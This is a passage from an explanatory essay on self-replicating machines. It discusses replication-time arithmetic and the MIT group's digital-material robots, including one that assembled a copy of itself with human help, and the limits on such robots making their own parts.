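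Doubling the number of arms halves the time needed to build a copy only if the machine stays equally complicated. If the extra arms also double the number of operations required, copying takes just as long as before.

Freitas and Merkle used their trend to answer a question from the engineer George Friedman, who asked where all the self-copying machines were if copying was so easy. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings. A machine shop that needed between a month and a year for each would take roughly 2 to 20 years. Investors would have to pay skilled operators all that time and might end up with an obsolete factory. Molecular machines that copied themselves in 1,000 seconds would finish in under six hours. (Freitas and Merkle give two and a half days, which seems to be an arithmetical slip.)

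The economic argument is reasonable for machines that need operators and produce nothing for sale while they replicate. It is weaker for an Autofac, which could do paid work between making copies of itself and would use AI instead of a machinist.

### Parts that fit in only a few positions

Neil Gershenfeld's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tries to give much larger parts an advantage that atoms have, which is that they are easy to count because they come in whole numbers. The group builds structures and robots from a few kinds of standard part that join in only a few positions. In *Discrete Robotic Construction*, a doctoral thesis from the group, Langford (2019) calls these "digital materials" and compares the parts to the 20 amino acids in proteins.

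If bricks have sloping surfaces that guide each one into the nearest allowed position, placement errors don't add up. When a robot lays 100 plain bricks in a row and places each one a millimetre too far from the last, the final brick is about 100 millimetres out of place. The sloping surfaces correct each error as long as it is less than about half the distance between allowed positions. A larger error would leave the brick firmly attached in the wrong place.

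*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) describes plastic lattice blocks whose allowed positions are 65 millimetres apart, so a block can be about 30 millimetres off and still slide into place. The MIT group's robots are accurate to about 10 millimetres, while most industrial robots are accurate to about 0.1 millimetres (Campbell, 2026, *Building blocks for a greener skyline*). The group's robots cost a few hundred dollars each instead of tens of thousands.

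Someone still has to make accurate parts. Langford's smallest parts had slots 0.25 millimetres wide, but a batch of circuit-board parts meant to fit them averaged 0.288 millimetres thick, so Langford had to polish them down with fine sandpaper. Errors in the parts can also add up even when errors in placing them don't. A row of 100 blocks that are each 0.1 millimetres too long is 10 millimetres too long.

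### What the MIT robots have built

Langford's parts were a few millimetres long and included struts, joints, coils, magnets and circuits. They could form a small motor that walks along a track. One assembly machine built electrical components from conducting and insulating parts, placing about one part every five seconds. Its flexible mountings let its fingers line up with the parts already in place and correct errors of up to half a millimetre. The finished structure could therefore be more accurate than the machine that built it.

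*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) describes a robot that assembled another robot. The first robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. It moves like an inchworm, gripping the structure with each end in turn. To make a copy, it stacks eight more modules. Each new module heats a layer of solder, which takes about six minutes to melt and set, and magnets correct small errors in alignment. Near the end, the first robot can't reach the top of the stack, so the unfinished robot bends to receive its last modules.

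A person handed over the modules one at a time and connected the new robot's power. The two robots then worked together on a small beam, and the group did not report a third robot. In walking tests, 7.1% of the steps failed, mainly because the robot couldn't tell when its grip had missed. At that rate, the chance of taking ten steps without a failure is about 48%. The parts can correct a small error but not a missed grip.

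The 2025 robots are better builders. They carry up to three large blocks, drop them roughly into place and step on them until they snap together. One robot built a 64-unit cube by placing only four blocks, at about one block a minute. Two robots built a small bench that could hold two people. Smith and colleagues designed the robots so that they might one day assemble each other, but did not test this.

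Building more robots could save a lot of time on a large job. Suppose the job takes one robot 1,000 hours and every robot can assemble a copy in 10 hours. Six rounds of copying take 60 hours and bring the total to 64 robots, which finish the job in another 16 hours. A seventh round would take 10 hours and save only about 8. Gershenfeld's group has worked on the harder problem of when to build more robots and how large to make them. In 2022 he told MIT News that a fully autonomous system was still years away.

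The robots also can't make their own parts. The 2024 robot's motors and control chips came from suppliers, and its modules included printed circuit boards and 3D-printed plastic. 3D printers made the blocks for the bench, and people fed the blocks to the robots. Langford's set had no battery. Langford accepted from the start that different parts would need different manufacturing processes, and standardized only the way they join. Cells also use different processes for different parts to some extent, since ribosomes make the proteins and enzymes make the RNA.

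So far the group has copied an advantage of molecules without getting close to molecular size. Its method could help a workcell like Hall's. With a few standard parts, each smaller workcell would have fewer shapes to make, and its arms could be less precise. But the milling machine would have to be as precise as before, and in the difficult middle range it would have the same problem with atoms.

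For now, the group is mainly working towards larger structures. MIT News' *Robotically assembled building blocks could make construction more efficient and sustainable* reports the group's 2026 estimates for a simple one-storey building made of steel or wooden blocks. A team of 20 robots would assemble it in about 99 hours on average, compared with 155 for existing methods, though a single robot would be much slower than either. The group plans a larger test in Bhutan, where a well-equipped workshop would make copies of the robots. In the NASA workshop report *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), Gershenfeld also lists "self-reproducing robots" among his current projects.
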